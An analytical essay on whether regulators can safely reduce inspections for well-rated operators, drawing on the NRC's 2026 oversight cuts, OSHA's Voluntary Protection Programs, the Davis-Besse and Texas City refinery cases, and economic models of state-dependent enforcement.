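The NRC promised in its publicity to lower the burden on operators "who demonstrate improved or sustained high performance". That describes earned relief, but the lower baseline applies equally to the two Column 2 reactors at Watts Bar. Regional offices can choose samples to suit each plant, and occasionally do more than the minimum at a weak one.

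Operators could lose the reduction only as a group. The memo recording the March decision says the NRC could re-adjust the programme after a "significant decline in safety performance". If the NRC restored the old baseline, well-run plants would lose the reduction along with badly run ones, and the owner of one reactor among 95 would have little influence over the outcome. This risk gives operators a reason to watch one another, which they already do through INPO. Marzano pointed out that the cuts leave the NRC relying more on operators to find their own faults. The Commission agreed to consider updating its agreement with INPO after a review due in December 2028.

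The cut also weakens the information behind the action matrix, because inspectors have fewer hours to find problems. Findings worse than green averaged about eight a year in the decade to 2024. If they fell in proportion to inspection hours, there would be about five a year, even with no improvement at the plants. The actual drop should be smaller, since equipment failures reveal some of these problems without an inspector. But some reactors that would have been in Column 2 could stay in Column 1, which would make the fleet's record look better.

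Operators' indicators, the other input, also become less certain because the NRC has ended the separate inspection that verified them. Inspectors will instead check them as part of other work.

The NRC publishes the level of risk that triggers more inspection of a single reactor, but it has set no such level for the industry as a whole. Crowell asked the staff to list, by the end of 2026, the indicators that would show the changes had harmed oversight. The March memo ordered reviews of the changes but left out his request. The Commission has also let the staff make future changes to the ROP without its approval, unless a majority of commissioners asks for a vote. Morgan Lewis notes that some of the notices to commissioners about such changes may not be public.

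Two senior members of Congress have since raised the same question. In a letter dated 18 September and published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026), Senator Patty Murray and Representative Marcy Kaptur asked Nieh what results would lead the NRC to restore a requirement it had removed. They also asked for the staff's formal dissents and the agency's analysis of possible effects on safety. Much of the letter concerns proposed changes to radiation limits, but the request also covers the inspection cuts.

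Even if the NRC noticed a decline, it might struggle to reverse the cut quickly. The Commission told the staff to prepare regional inspectors for licensing work as the agency's focus "shifts from oversight to licensing". The NRC expected to lose 291 people, or 10.8 per cent of its staff, during fiscal 2025, while under a hiring freeze with few exceptions. Seven resident inspector offices were less than 90 per cent staffed in 2025, although the NRC reported an improvement on earlier years. GAO's *Nuclear Power*, published on 28 September 2026, called on the agency to better assess its workforce needs as it prepares for a large increase in licence applications.

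Crowell (2026) told a Senate committee in May that asking the NRC's staff to do more with less was "an unsustainable dynamic". In his earlier vote on the inspection cuts, he recalled a lesson from the Three Mile Island accident, which was that the NRC had been so preoccupied with licensing new plants that it paid too little attention to those already running.

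## Whether the rating measures the danger

Inspecting a well-rated operator less is safe only if the rating reflects the risk of serious harm. OSHA and the NRC have both given top ratings to plants that were close to a serious accident.

### Luck and the injury rate

A site with 100 full-time workers and a long-run TCIR of 3.0, equal to its industry's average, should have 9 recordable cases in three years. The actual number depends partly on chance and could easily be 6 or 12. OSHA's test requires a rate below the industry average, so the site passes with 8 cases (a rate of 2.7) and fails with 9 (a rate of 3.0).

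If cases happen independently of each other, the chance of 8 or fewer comes from the Poisson distribution, the standard formula for counts of random events:

P(8 or fewer) = e⁻⁹ × (1 + 9 + 9²/2! + … + 9⁸/8!) ≈ 0.46

So an average site has a nearly even chance of looking better than average. The same calculation for other sites shows how much that chance depends on size.

| Site's true rate | Chance of passing with 100 workers | Chance of passing with 1,000 workers |
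|---|---|---|
| 2.0 (a third better than average) | 85% | Over 99% |
| 3.0 (average) | 46% | 44% |
| 4.0 (a third worse than average) | 16% | Under 1% |

The test works well for large sites, but about one in six small sites that are clearly worse than average still pass. Under OSHA's actual rules, the choice of three yearly averages makes passing easier and the DART rate makes it harder.

Even at a small site, a pass is some evidence of a low rate. A site with a true rate of 2.0 is more than five times as likely to pass as one with a true rate of 4.0.

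### Disasters that haven't happened yet

Explosions and reactor accidents are so rare that a clean record is much weaker evidence of safety. If a site has a chance p of a disaster each year, its chance of going n years without one is (1 − p)ⁿ, or roughly e⁻ᵖⁿ. This chance falls to 5 per cent when p × n is about 3. So after n years without a disaster, one can be 95 per cent confident only that the yearly risk is below about 3/n, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

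Fifteen clean years therefore show that a site's risk is below about 20 per cent a year, which nobody would call safe. OSHA's Elite status requires only five years without a death or catastrophe. (The rule is rough for so short a period, but the exact limit is still 45 per cent a year.)

Showing that the risk is below 1 in 1,000 a year takes about 3,000 clean site-years. Thirty refineries would need a century to collect them, and the NRC's 95 reactors would need about 32 years. Even then, the result would apply to the group's average, and one plant could be far more dangerous than the rest.

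A record without explosions also does little to distinguish good plants from bad ones. A plant with a 1 in 100 chance of an explosion each year has an 86 per cent chance of going 15 years without one, and a plant with a tenth of that risk has a chance of just over 98 per cent. To tell them apart, a regulator has to look at something that happens more often than explosions.

### Cuts, falls and explosions

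Injuries happen more often and companies already count them, so a company may use its injury rate as a guide to the larger danger, as BP did at its US refineries.

In March 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, killed 15 people and injured 180. In response to an urgent recommendation from the US Chemical Safety Board (CSB), an independent federal agency that investigates chemical accidents, BP's board set up an 11-member panel to examine safety at its five US refineries (Department of Energy, 2007). James Baker, a former secretary of state, led the panel. *Impact of BP Baker Report* (Rodriguez et al., 2011) describes how the panel interviewed people, visited refineries, carried out a survey and reviewed documents.

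The Baker Panel, formally the BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), distinguished process safety from personal safety, which concerns accidents such as falls and cuts. BP had greatly improved its personal safety, but it had "mistakenly interpreted improving personal injury rates as an indication of acceptable process safety performance", according to a passage Izundu quotes. CSB's *U.S. Chemical Safety Board Concludes Organizational and Safety Deficiencies at All Levels* reports that the panel found "material deficiencies" at all five refineries. BP paid for the panel's work, which makes its criticism of BP more credible.

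BP could not have seen the danger of an explosion in its injury rate, as some arithmetic shows. Suppose a refinery with 500 workers has an explosion once in 100 years that injures 20 people. That averages 0.2 injuries a year, or 0.04 per 100 workers. OSHA rounds injury rates to one decimal place, so the explosion's long-run contribution disappears. The refinery could become twice as likely to explode without any visible change in its rate, whereas a new rule about gloves might lower the rate noticeably.

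Comparing a plant's injury rate with its industry's average doesn't help measure the danger. Chemical and oil companies have historically reported fewer injuries per worker than manufacturers in general, and a plant can beat their average by having fewer sprains.

### An explosion at a Star refinery

The boiler explosion at Valero's refinery in December 2009 also happened in Texas City. It killed Tommy Manis, a technician who had never worked on that boiler. He and his co-workers had tried more than a dozen times to start it, unaware that gas was building up inside.

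The Center for Public Integrity reported that two explosions had occurred inside the boiler's furnace in the previous 15 months. After the second, Valero determined that gas had built up and ignited. OSHA later found that the company had not adequately investigated the first explosion, trained its workers or made sure the boiler met widely accepted safety standards.

In May 2009, two months after the boiler's second explosion, an OSHA team came to decide whether to reapprove the refinery, which had been in the VPP for almost eight years. The team did a compressed review and did not mention the boiler in its report. The Labor Department said afterwards that the review had focused on the requirements of the VPP, and that "the required programs and processes were in place". If that is right, a site could meet the requirements while still using a boiler that had exploded twice.

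A full inspection might have missed the boiler too. But in 2007, on the CSB's advice, OSHA had begun a special programme of refinery inspections focused on process safety, because refineries had more deaths and catastrophes than the next three industries combined. About 30 refineries were exempt from these inspections, the ones most relevant to their main danger, because they were in the VPP.

OSHA inspected two refineries outside the VPP that belonged to another oil company, Marathon, and alleged 61 violations. It did not inspect the company's two VPP refineries under the inspection programme. A worker at one of them, in Robinson, Illinois, had died in January 2007 after toxic fumes overcame him. OSHA found five serious violations there, nearly all of them breaches of the process safety standard, and reapproved the refinery as a Star site the following year.

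The Center also counted fires at refineries under federal OSHA in 2009 and 2010. VPP sites made up about 30 per cent of the refineries but had at least 21 of the 55 fires, or 38 per cent. This is some evidence that they were not much safer, since they would have had only about 10 of the fires if they had caught fire half as often as other refineries. It doesn't show that they were more dangerous, because a difference as large as that between 30 and 38 per cent would arise by chance about one time in eight. The comparison is uncertain, because the Center relied partly on news reports and did not say whether the VPP refineries were larger.

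### OSHA's questions for chemical plants

VPP sites that handle highly hazardous chemicals have to answer extra questions. In a version from about 2012, OSHA estimated that this would take 40 hours. The first topic is "management of change", the checks a company makes before it alters its equipment or the way it runs a process. OSHA asks, for example, whether the amount of material going through the plant has changed from the original design rate, and whether the site formally reviewed the change. Such a change matters because a safety valve large enough for the original flow may be too small for a greater one.

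These are the right sort of questions because the answers can reveal a danger before anyone gets hurt. A process safety auditor can check the answers when the team visits. Between visits, though, OSHA has only the site's own account, and a site that has overlooked a hazard will probably leave it out of its answers.

The conditions for Elite status rely mostly on the older kind of evidence, such as injury rates and citations. An explosion that injures one person and leads to no citation would not disqualify a site. OSHA may ask Elite sites to address hazards of particular interest in their annual reports, but it does not say that the answers affect a site's status. OSHA will evaluate Elite after five years, and the only reason it gives for possibly ending the scheme is that too few sites join or qualify.

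### The hole at Davis-Besse

Davis-Besse, a reactor in northwestern Ohio, is a more troubling case than the refineries because the NRC designed its ratings with catastrophe in mind.

A steel head more than six inches thick covers the reactor vessel, and tubes called nozzles pass through the head. The cooling water in the vessel contains boric acid, which helps control the nuclear reaction. If a nozzle cracks, the water can leak out and the acid can corrode the steel.

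In March 2002, while the reactor was shut down, workers found that acid had made a pineapple-sized hole in the reactor head. According to GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), all that remained at the bottom was a stainless steel lining less than a third of an inch thick, which had bulged slightly and begun to crack. If the lining had burst, cooling water would have escaped, and if the backup systems had also failed, the core would probably have melted. The NRC's preliminary estimate was that the reactor could have run for another 2 to 13 months before the head gave way.

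NRC investigators concluded that the corrosion had gone unnoticed for at least four years. Throughout that time, the NRC regarded the plant's owner, FirstEnergy, as a good performer. After the ROP began in April 2000, the plant received only green results.

There had been plenty of signs.

| Sign | What happened | Why it did not affect the rating |
|---|---|---|
| Leakage from an unknown source | It rose from 0.06 gallons a minute to as much as 0.8, and was still 0.15 to 0.25 after a repair in 1999 | The indicator stayed green up to 0.5 |
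| Boric acid on the air coolers | Staff cleaned the coolers 28 times between late 1998 and May 2001, having seldom needed to before | Cleaning became routine maintenance |
| Clogged filters on radiation monitors | Staff went from changing them monthly to as often as daily, and a laboratory found rust in them | NRC inspectors noted the rust in 1999 but did not pursue its source |
| Deposits on the vessel head | Staff found them in 1996, 1998 and 2000, when some were red-brown | Inspectors expected FirstEnergy to deal with them |

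The leak indicator tracked the right danger but was much too coarse. FirstEnergy later estimated that the nozzle beside the hole had leaked only 0.025 gallons a minute, a twentieth of the rate that would have turned the indicator white. The measurement varied so much from day to day that it was sometimes negative.

NRC's *Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation Lessons-Learned Task Force Report* notes that the indicator would have been white in 1999 if the ROP had existed then. A faulty relief valve caused most of the leakage that year, so the warning would have come mainly from the valve rather than from the damage to the vessel head. It would still have led to a supplemental inspection, and inspectors might have asked what else was leaking.

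### Why the inspectors missed it

The NRC had resident inspectors at Davis-Besse throughout. One of them learned in April 2000 that there was boric acid on the vessel head, but did not think it was important and did not tell his supervisor. A FirstEnergy official told GAO that he had shown an inspector photographs of the rust-coloured deposits. The inspector didn't remember seeing them, but said he would not have considered them significant at the time.

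Inspectors could have known that leaking boric acid was dangerous. Industry research had shown that it could eat through as much as four inches of steel a year, and the NRC had been warning operators about the problem since the 1980s. But the agency's procedure for inspecting how plants controlled this corrosion was optional. Inspectors used it at only 15 reactors in ten years, and the NRC cancelled it in 2001 for lack of use.

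The plant's good reputation made the problem worse. Regional officials spent much less time discussing good performers at their review meetings and were busy with plants that had known problems. A senior engineer post covering Davis-Besse was vacant for most of a year from June 1997 and again from September 1999 to May 2000. GAO found that inspectors spent fewer hours there than normal as a result.

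About two and a half years passed between inspections of how the plant found and fixed its own problems. When a team came in February 2001, it chose which problems to examine from a list of brief summaries. The summary for the vessel head mentioned "boric acid leakage from the weep holes". The full report described red-brown deposits and put the amount at 15 gallons, but the team did not select this problem.

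Officials asked fewer questions because they thought well of the plant, so they had less evidence that might have led them to lower its rating. The ROP reduces this problem by giving every reactor a baseline inspection, but an inspector still has to decide which of several hundred problem reports a month to read closely.

The clearest warning about Davis-Besse was that by late 2001 all six other reactors from the same manufacturer had cracked nozzles. The NRC drafted an order to shut the plant down by the end of December, but then let FirstEnergy keep it running until mid-February. A rating based on a plant's own record leaves out evidence from other plants, which can be the best available when several plants share a design.

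### What the NRC changed

The NRC task force concluded that the damage was preventable. It blamed the NRC and the industry for not learning from earlier leaks, FirstEnergy for not giving safety problems enough attention, and the NRC for not putting together what its staff knew. It made 51 recommendations, and senior managers endorsed all but two, according to the NRC's *Davis-Besse Lessons Learned Task Force*.

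GAO thought this did not go far enough. FirstEnergy had put production ahead of safety. Mainly because of the cost, it had postponed for more than a decade a modification that would have made the vessel head easier to inspect. Neither the indicators nor the inspections directly measured such attitudes. GAO recommended that the NRC find a way to spot a decline in attitudes toward safety early, but the NRC disagreed.

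The NRC required much more thorough examinations of vessel heads and trained inspectors to recognise boric acid corrosion. It also told them to review all of an operator's reports of problems with the plant and to look for patterns going back five years. GAO expected the new work to take at least 200 hours per reactor each year. At Davis-Besse, a special panel oversaw the plant during a two-year shutdown, and the NRC kept following up until it was satisfied in 2009 that FirstEnergy had fixed its organisational problems.

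The ROP now covers safety culture to some extent, but cross-cutting themes don't affect a plant's rating, and the safety culture reviews in Columns 3 and 4 start only after the rating has fallen. Davis-Besse's rating didn't fall until workers found the hole. The NRC then judged the problem red, with no earlier white or yellow result as a warning.

Some of the 2026 cuts bring back conditions that the task force criticised. The NRC will now send its problem-resolution team every three years, a longer gap than the one at Davis-Besse. It has also raised the threshold for recording a finding. When the ROP began in 2000, the NRC limited inspection reports to issues of more than minor significance, and GAO found that the reports on Davis-Besse then stopped mentioning the leakage. Another hole in a vessel head is unlikely now that people know to check for one, but the next slow fault may develop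 in a part that nobody is inspecting.

### Pressure on the numbers

All of these problems can arise when operators report honestly. A rating also gives them a reason not to.

The site with 100 workers would pass with 8 cases in three years but fail with 9, so a manager could turn a failure into a pass by leaving one sprained wrist off the log. A larger site with a true rate of 3.6 would have to leave out one case in four to report 2.7.

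VPP membership brings companies more than freedom from routine inspections. They use the VPP flag to attract workers, and the Center for Public Integrity reported that Valero's refinery in Texas City got a local tax break. If a company also pays a bonus for a month without injuries, colleagues can press a worker not to report one, because a single report loses the whole crew its bonus. Managers can apply the same pressure, as some employees had told GAO.

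OSHA has run special inspections for false or inaccurate injury records, but VPP sites were also exempt from those. The sites with the most to gain from a low injury rate therefore missed an independent check on it, although VPP teams do check a site's injury log.

Under-reporting doesn't always favour the sites in the VPP. The industry average also comes from employers' records, so if every site left out the same share of its injuries, the comparison would still be fair. It becomes unfair when some sites record a larger share than others. Suppose an industry's true rate is 4.3 but its employers record only 70 per cent of cases, giving a published average of 3.0. A site with a true rate of 3.5 that records every case is safer than average but still fails, because its recorded rate is above the published average. It could pass by hiding some of its injuries, but it would then be less likely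 to investigate them.

People can also spoil a measure without meaning to deceive anyone. Davis-Besse's staff twice moved the points where the radiation monitors sampled the air, so the filters clogged less often. The NRC task force thought this might have made the monitors worse at detecting leaks. The staff were apparently trying to keep the monitors running, and nothing suggests they were protecting the plant's rating. But the clogged filters were a symptom of a leak, and the staff had made that symptom less visible while the leak continued.

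### How much a visit can add

Defenders of the VPP reply that OSHA's teams also visit a site and interview its workers, so the rating doesn't depend on injury figures alone. In 2010 Charles Drevna, then president of the refiners' trade association, wrote to OSHA that exempting VPP refineries from the special inspections had not made their evaluations less rigorous.

Visits are a good way to catch false figures, because they turned up the mismatches that GAO found at 35 per cent of the sites it could check. They also help when a small site's low rate may be due to luck, since a team can see whether the site has machine guards, working ventilation and managers who act on complaints.

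It is a weaker answer to rare disasters, because the team has to find the right piece of equipment and understand what is wrong with it. OSHA's team at Valero evidently did not do this, even though the boiler had already exploded twice. In 2000, Davis-Besse's own quality assurance staff praised the "aggressive cleaning" of the vessel head when much of the acid was still there. They had judged the cleaning from paperwork, without looking at the head or watching the videos of it.

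Interviews can help, because workers often know about problems that managers have left out of their reports. But someone has to follow up on what they say. In 1998 a worker at Davis-Besse complained that he might breathe in boric acid dust while repairing an air cooler. The company's investigators confirmed the acid was on the cooler but did not find its source.

A visit is therefore most useful when the team includes a specialist in the plant's main hazard, chooses for itself what to examine and traces unexplained problems to their cause. Visits also have to be frequent enough. OSHA may now leave an Elite site for eight years between evaluations, but no more than 15 months passed between the first explosion in Valero's boiler and the one that killed Manis.

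## Why the threat of losing relief can make operators comply

A rating can change how an operator behaves as well as measure it. An employer that values its place in the VPP may repair a guardrail it would otherwise have left broken, because it could lose that place after an accident or a bad review. Economists and criminologists have studied how far a regulator can rely on this effect, mostly in pollution control, where there are few inspectors and fines are small.

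### The puzzle of small fines

American factories seemed to comply with pollution rules most of the time, even where penalties were rare and small. In an average year Connecticut issued notices for about 800 violations but imposed penalties in only 21 cases, according to Heyes (2000), in *Implementing Environmental Regulation*. Those penalties averaged $221, or less than $6 per known violation. Under the standard economic account, factories should have broken the rules freely, because a firm compares the cost of obeying a rule with the expected fine for breaking it, which is the size of the fine multiplied by the chance of having to pay it.

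Some of that compliance may not have been real. Agencies usually count a plant as compliant until they can show otherwise, and GAO estimated in 1979 that only 3 per cent of the plants officially in full compliance with air pollution limits really were. But Heyes also cites a White House study which found that although 65 per cent of plants broke the limits at some point, they did so only 11 per cent of the time, which is still more compliance than a $6 penalty explains.

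### Harrington's two groups

The economist Winston Harrington proposed an explanation, now known as state-dependent enforcement (Harrington (1988), in *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted*). The regulator divides firms into a trusted group and a targeted group, then follows three rules:

1. It inspects targeted firms more often and fines them more.
2. If inspectors find a trusted firm breaking the rules, the firm moves to the targeted group.
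3. If inspectors find a targeted firm complying, the firm has some chance of moving back.

In *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement*, Cason and Gangadharan (2006) tested the model in a laboratory with figures that show how it works.

| | Trusted | Targeted |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of inspection each period | 20% | 50% |
| Fine | 50 | 300 |
| Expected fine | 10 | 150 |
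| Cost of complying | 200 | 200 |

Complying costs more than the expected fine in both groups, so a firm that thought only about the present would always cheat. But suppose the firm gives next period's costs 90 per cent of the weight of today's, and that a targeted firm has a 90 per cent chance of release after a clean inspection. If it cheats when trusted and complies when targeted, its long-run costs from each starting point are

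trusted = 10 + 0.9 × (0.8 × trusted + 0.2 × targeted)

targeted = 200 + 0.9 × (0.45 × trusted + 0.55 × targeted)

These give a cost of about 599 for a firm that starts in the trusted group and 877 for one that starts in the targeted group. Returning to the trusted group is worth the difference, about 277, or 250 after discounting. A targeted firm that complies has a 45 per cent chance (0.5 × 0.9) of returning next period, and that chance is worth about 112. The net cost of complying is therefore 200 − 112 = 88, which is less than the 150 cost of cheating, so the firm complies.

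The result depends on how likely the regulator is to release a firm after a clean inspection. If the chance is only 10 per cent, it is worth a little over 20 to the firm, which keeps cheating.

In this model, firms with very low compliance costs always comply, and firms with very high costs never do. Firms in between, like the one above, comply only while the regulator is targeting them. That firm would spend 69 per cent of its time in the trusted group and would cheat whenever it was there.

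That result is awkward for earned relief, which depends on trusted operators behaving well. The threat of demotion gives a trusted firm no reason to comply, because the worst that can happen in the targeted group is having to pay for compliance, which it would already be doing if it complied now. To keep a trusted firm complying, a downgrade has to harm it in some further way, such as by damaging its reputation or bringing disruptive inspections.

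### How much standing has to be worth

Call that further loss L. The following case is an illustration with invented figures. Obeying a rule costs a firm $10,000 a year, the fine for breaking it is $20,000, and the yearly chance of an inspection that would reveal the violation is 0.1. The expected fine is $2,000, so the firm cheats. If a downgrade may follow, the firm complies when

chance of inspection × (fine + chance of downgrade × L) ≥ cost of complying

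With a certain downgrade, this is 0.1 × ($20,000 + L) ≥ $10,000, so L must be at least $80,000.

| Yearly chance of inspection | Chance that a violation, once found, leads to a downgrade | Smallest L that makes the firm comply |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Certain | $80,000 |
| 0.1 | One in three | $240,000 |
| 0.02 | Certain | $480,000 |
| 0.02 | One in three | $1,440,000 |

Rare inspections and lenient officials both increase how much standing must be worth to make operators comply, and their effects multiply. Standing must be worth 18 times as much in a scheme with both as in a scheme with neither.

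These sums are large compared with what the firm saves. A site that OSHA terminates over an enforcement matter must wait three years to reapply. If a downgrade lasted that long, an L of $80,000 would mean that standing was worth about $27,000 a year, nearly three times the yearly cost of obeying the rule.

A single all-or-nothing loss also does little to deter further violations by a firm that has already decided to risk one. Suppose the firm could ignore two such rules, and one inspection would reveal both violations. It would save $20,000 and expect to lose 0.1 × ($40,000 + $80,000) = $12,000. An L of $80,000 deters one violation but not two, because the firm can lose its standing only once. Economists call this the problem of marginal deterrence, and it is a good reason to have several rating levels, so that an operator that has lost one level can still lose another.

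### Refinements to the model

Harrington assumed that firms should enter the targeted group because of their record. Friesen (2001), in *Targeting Enforcement to Improve Compliance with Environmental Regulations*, worked out which arrangement needs the fewest inspections. In her scheme, the regulator moves firms into the targeted group at random, never inspects the trusted group, and releases a targeted firm as soon as an inspector finds it complying. With the laboratory's costs and maximum fine, her scheme makes the firm comply 31 per cent of the time with about 40 per cent fewer inspections than the best version of Harrington's.

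A regulator that never checked its trusted firms would be hard to defend. But if it did check them, the firms would know that they might be targeted next year whatever their record, unlike a VPP site in good standing.

Friesen also showed that targeting saves nothing if the regulator wants every firm to comply all the time. Trusted firms then have to comply too, and in her model they do so only if the expected fine in their own group is at least as large as the cost of complying. She suggested that regulators would want nearly full compliance for toxic substances. So targeting saves nothing for hazards where a single lapse could be a disaster, unless losing trusted status itself harms the firm.

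Harrington and Jon Harford found another drawback in 1991, which is that two firms with identical costs can end up controlling their pollution by different amounts because only one is in the targeted group. This makes a given reduction in pollution more expensive than necessary. Harrington and Harford still concluded that, once the regulator has chosen a standard, treating firms according to their record is the cheapest way to reach a given level of compliance. Heyes adds that adjusting the standard as well can often reduce the combined cost of pollution control and monitoring.

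In 1984, Greenberg proposed a third group, for habitual offenders, that firms could never leave. In theory, this greatly reduces cheating. But Cason and Gangadharan point out that if inspectors sometimes accuse a compliant firm by mistake, every firm eventually ends up in that group. Permanent expulsion is therefore a poor response to evidence as uncertain as a single death.

The model also assumes that all firms are alike and that the regulator knows what compliance costs them. Raymond (1999), in *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted*, showed that Harrington's results may not hold without those assumptions.

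### Tests in the laboratory and at real plants

Cason and Gangadharan had 114 students play the part of firms for money. With the figures in the table above and a 90 per cent chance of release, the students complied 11 per cent of the time when trusted and 63 per cent when targeted. The model predicts 0 and 100 per cent. When the chance of release fell to 10 per cent, targeted students still complied 51 per cent of the time, though the model predicts they never would. The prospect of regaining trust affected compliance, but much less than the model predicts.

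There is less evidence from real plants, because nobody knows what uninspected firms are doing. *The Enforcement Of Pollution Control Laws* (Helland, 1998) found that regulators inspected US pulp and paper mills more often for about one quarter after finding a violation. Mills also reported more of their own violations after inspectors had caught one, apparently to show they were willing to cooperate. This fits Harrington's account, but Shimshack and Ward (2002) read the same results as showing that regulators targeted only a small subset of firms.

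The most detailed study, *Escalation of Scrutiny* (Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer, 2018), covers air pollution. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) labels some plants "high priority violators", which brings more inspections and larger fines. The study describes a Texas refinery that got the label in 2011 after someone closed a valve that should have stayed open. The next year it was fined twice as much for a minor release as it had been for similar ones before. The refinery lost the label in 2013, after investing twice in pollution control.

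The study used 2.3 million quarterly plant records from 2007 to 2013 to estimate what each part of the system costs a plant. The label alone cost a plant as much as a $10,900 fine every quarter, possibly because it damaged the plant's reputation. This is a rare measurement of something like L. The cost is fairly small compared with that of a typical investment in pollution control, which was equivalent to a $480,000 fine. A plant would have to carry the label for 11 years before the label alone justified the investment, so the label must work together with the fines and inspections.

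In the published version, Blundell and colleagues (2020) estimated that without escalation, pollution damage would rise by 164 per cent if total fines stayed the same, and fines would have to rise by 519 per cent to keep pollution constant. These estimates come from simulations that assume plants weigh their future costs, so they show how much escalation matters if plants behave that way, but are weaker evidence that plants actually do.

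High compliance with small fines doesn't prove that Harrington was right either, because a regulator can also get compliance by bargaining. In *Regulatory dealing*, Heyes and Rickman (1999) suggest that the EPA tolerates some violations in return for compliance elsewhere. If two rules each cost a firm 15 to obey and the maximum fine for each is 10, the firm will break both. But if the agency offers to ignore one violation in return for compliance with the other rule, the firm will accept, because obeying one rule costs 15 and the two fines would cost 20. OSHA makes a similar bargain with VPP sites, where it is reluctant to fine employers for what its evaluation teams find and the employers offer candour in return.

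### Responsive regulation

The firms in Harrington's model comply only when it costs them less than violating. Ayres and Braithwaite (1992), in *Responsive Regulation*, assume more mixed motives. They argue that many managers want to obey the law and may resent being treated as cheats by an inspector. They recommend that regulators try persuasion first and escalate to warnings, fines, prosecution and finally the loss of a licence only as each milder step fails. They draw these steps as a pyramid because most cases should end near the bottom.

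The idea builds on *tit-for-tat*, a strategy in which each side cooperates until the other stops, then retaliates, and forgives once the other cooperates again. Scholz argued in *Cooperation, Deterrence, and the Ecology of Regulatory Enforcement* (1984) that a regulator could sustain cooperation this way with firms that expected to keep dealing with it. Braithwaite noted in *Convergence in Models of Regulatory Strategy* that theories based on self-interest and theories based on duty both support regulation that is "contingently tough and forgiving". He added that regulators can be gentle more easily if they have severe penalties in reserve and a range of milder ones.

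The two theories disagree most about the trusted operator. In Harrington's model it cheats because the regulator trusts it, whereas Ayres and Braithwaite expect trust to encourage it to comply. The laboratory result favours Harrington, but the students were playing for a few dollars and had no colleagues who could be hurt and no professional pride in a safe plant. *Environmental Enforcement and Compliance* (Alm and Shimshack, 2014) reviewed research on pollution, workplace safety and tax, and concluded that deterrence has important effects but cannot fully explain how firms behave.

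Braithwaite argued in *Rewards and Regulation* (2002) that punishment is more useful than reward in regulation, because firms offered a reward tend to look for ways to game the system. A manager does this by leaving a sprained wrist off the injury log to keep the site's VPP status. Braithwaite later added a "pyramid of supports" to the pyramid of sanctions so that industry leaders could raise their own standards and then those of other firms, which is much closer to what OSHA hopes the VPP will do.

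The NRC's action matrix looks a lot like the pyramid, with a shutdown order at the top. OSHA has conditional and inactive status below termination, but a site keeps its exemption from programmed inspection under both statuses.

### Detection at an exempt site

A VPP site gets more visits from OSHA than most workplaces. OSHA reviews it every four years, so the chance of a visit in any one year is 0.25, compared with less than 0.01 for an average workplace. But OSHA schedules the visit in advance, so a site could neglect a rule for three years and obey it in the fourth. If the review team finds a violation, the site usually gets up to 90 days to correct it and pays no fine.

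In the illustration, that removes the fine from the calculation and leaves only the risk of a downgrade. If one such violation in 20 led to a site losing its standing, L would have to be at least $800,000 ($10,000 ÷ 0.25 × 20). At an Elite site reviewed every eight years, L would have to be at least $1.6 million.

Between reviews, OSHA depends on accidents and worker complaints to reveal hazards. Workers see the site every day and can report a blocked exit the same afternoon, so their complaints could make detection far more likely than inspectors could. A site that silences its workers therefore removes most of the remaining risk of being caught. Workers are less help with hazards they can't recognise, such as an undersized relief valve.

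A reactor's good rating doesn't reduce the chance of detection in this way, because the baseline programme and the resident inspectors remain. A downgrade to Column 2 can therefore have some effect even if it is mild. The 2026 cut in inspection hours weakens this effect across the whole fleet. If the chance of detection in the illustration fell by 42 per cent, in line with the hours, the required L would rise from $80,000 to about $150,000. The real increase should be smaller, because some faults come to light without an inspection.

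### When the threat fails

The threat of losing relief works only if operators weigh the risk, and some don't. In Norway, official audits reduced manufacturers' hazardous waste violations by 15 to 23 percentage points, but a notice that audits would become more frequent had no such effect, according to *Innovations in Environmental Compliance*, from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research. The regulator had issued so many warnings before that firms may have ignored this one. Davis-Besse's owner did weigh costs when it put off modifying the vessel head for more than a decade. But the staff who kept cleaning acid off the air coolers seem not to have understood the danger, and the threat of a penalty can't deter people who don't know they are making a mistake.

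Operators that do calculate whether to comply may respond very differently to the same threat. Shimshack and Ward (2019) argue that it isn't clear a regulator should punish a frequent violator's next offence more harshly than an occasional violator's, because the frequent violator may respond less to punishment. If it breaks the rules because obeying them is very expensive, moving inspectors there from a trusted site may achieve little.

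Inspectors also have to be able to see the violation. Heyes describes how firms can make themselves harder to inspect, for instance by building "sanitized areas" that exist mainly to look clean. In his model, more frequent inspections encourage firms to do this, while more thorough ones discourage it. This result supports OSHA's practice of sending a team for several days, provided the team chooses where to look.

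The relief must also be worth something. An ordinary VPP site would rarely get a programmed inspection even without the exemption. If an inspection would cost the employer $50,000 in fines and disruption, and the chance of one is 1 in 175 each year, the exemption is worth less than $300 a year, which would hardly pay for writing the annual self-evaluation. The rest of L has to come from the flag, the reputation and any local tax break. A refinery that OSHA would otherwise inspect for weeks has much more to lose.

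Finally, the regulator must be willing to punish the operators it has held up as examples. About two-thirds of the VPP sites in the audits of deaths and serious violations kept their standing, which corresponds to the one-in-three case in the table. Outside pressure can make officials more reluctant. Helland found that inspections of paper mills depended partly on the economic condition of the surrounding community, and took this as a sign that interest groups can influence targeting.

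Removing one prominent site might improve compliance at many others. Shimshack and Ward (2005), in *Regulator reputation, enforcement, and environmental compliance*, found that one additional fine for water pollution reduced violations across the state by about two-thirds, because other plants revised their opinion of the regulator. Operators would presumably also notice if a site kept its status after a death and several serious violations.

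Making standing more valuable won't necessarily solve the problem, because officials may be more reluctant to take it away. If L doubled from $240,000 to $480,000 but the chance of a downgrade halved from one in three to one in six, the firm would be as tempted to cheat as before.

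## Whether rated operators are safer and what inspection adds

Under earned relief, working for a top rating may make an operator safer, but going without routine inspections may make it less safe. For example, if a site's injuries fell by 20 per cent while it prepared for the VPP and rose by 5 per cent once the inspections stopped, its workers would still be better off, but they would be worse off if the preparation had changed nothing. Researchers know a good deal about how inspections affect safety but very little about the effect of the rating.

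### The half-the-average claim

OSHA's main evidence for the VPP is that its members have few injuries. OSHA's *Voluntary Protection Programs*, an evaluation of injury rates in 2024, covers 1,006 federal sites outside construction. On average, their TCIR was 53 per cent below that of their industries, and their DART rate was 59 per cent below. Almost half recorded no cases. OSHA reported nearly the same gap for fiscal 2007, at 54 and 53 per cent. It describes the 2024 gap as 3,605 injuries "avoided", which assumes that each site would otherwise have had an average rate.

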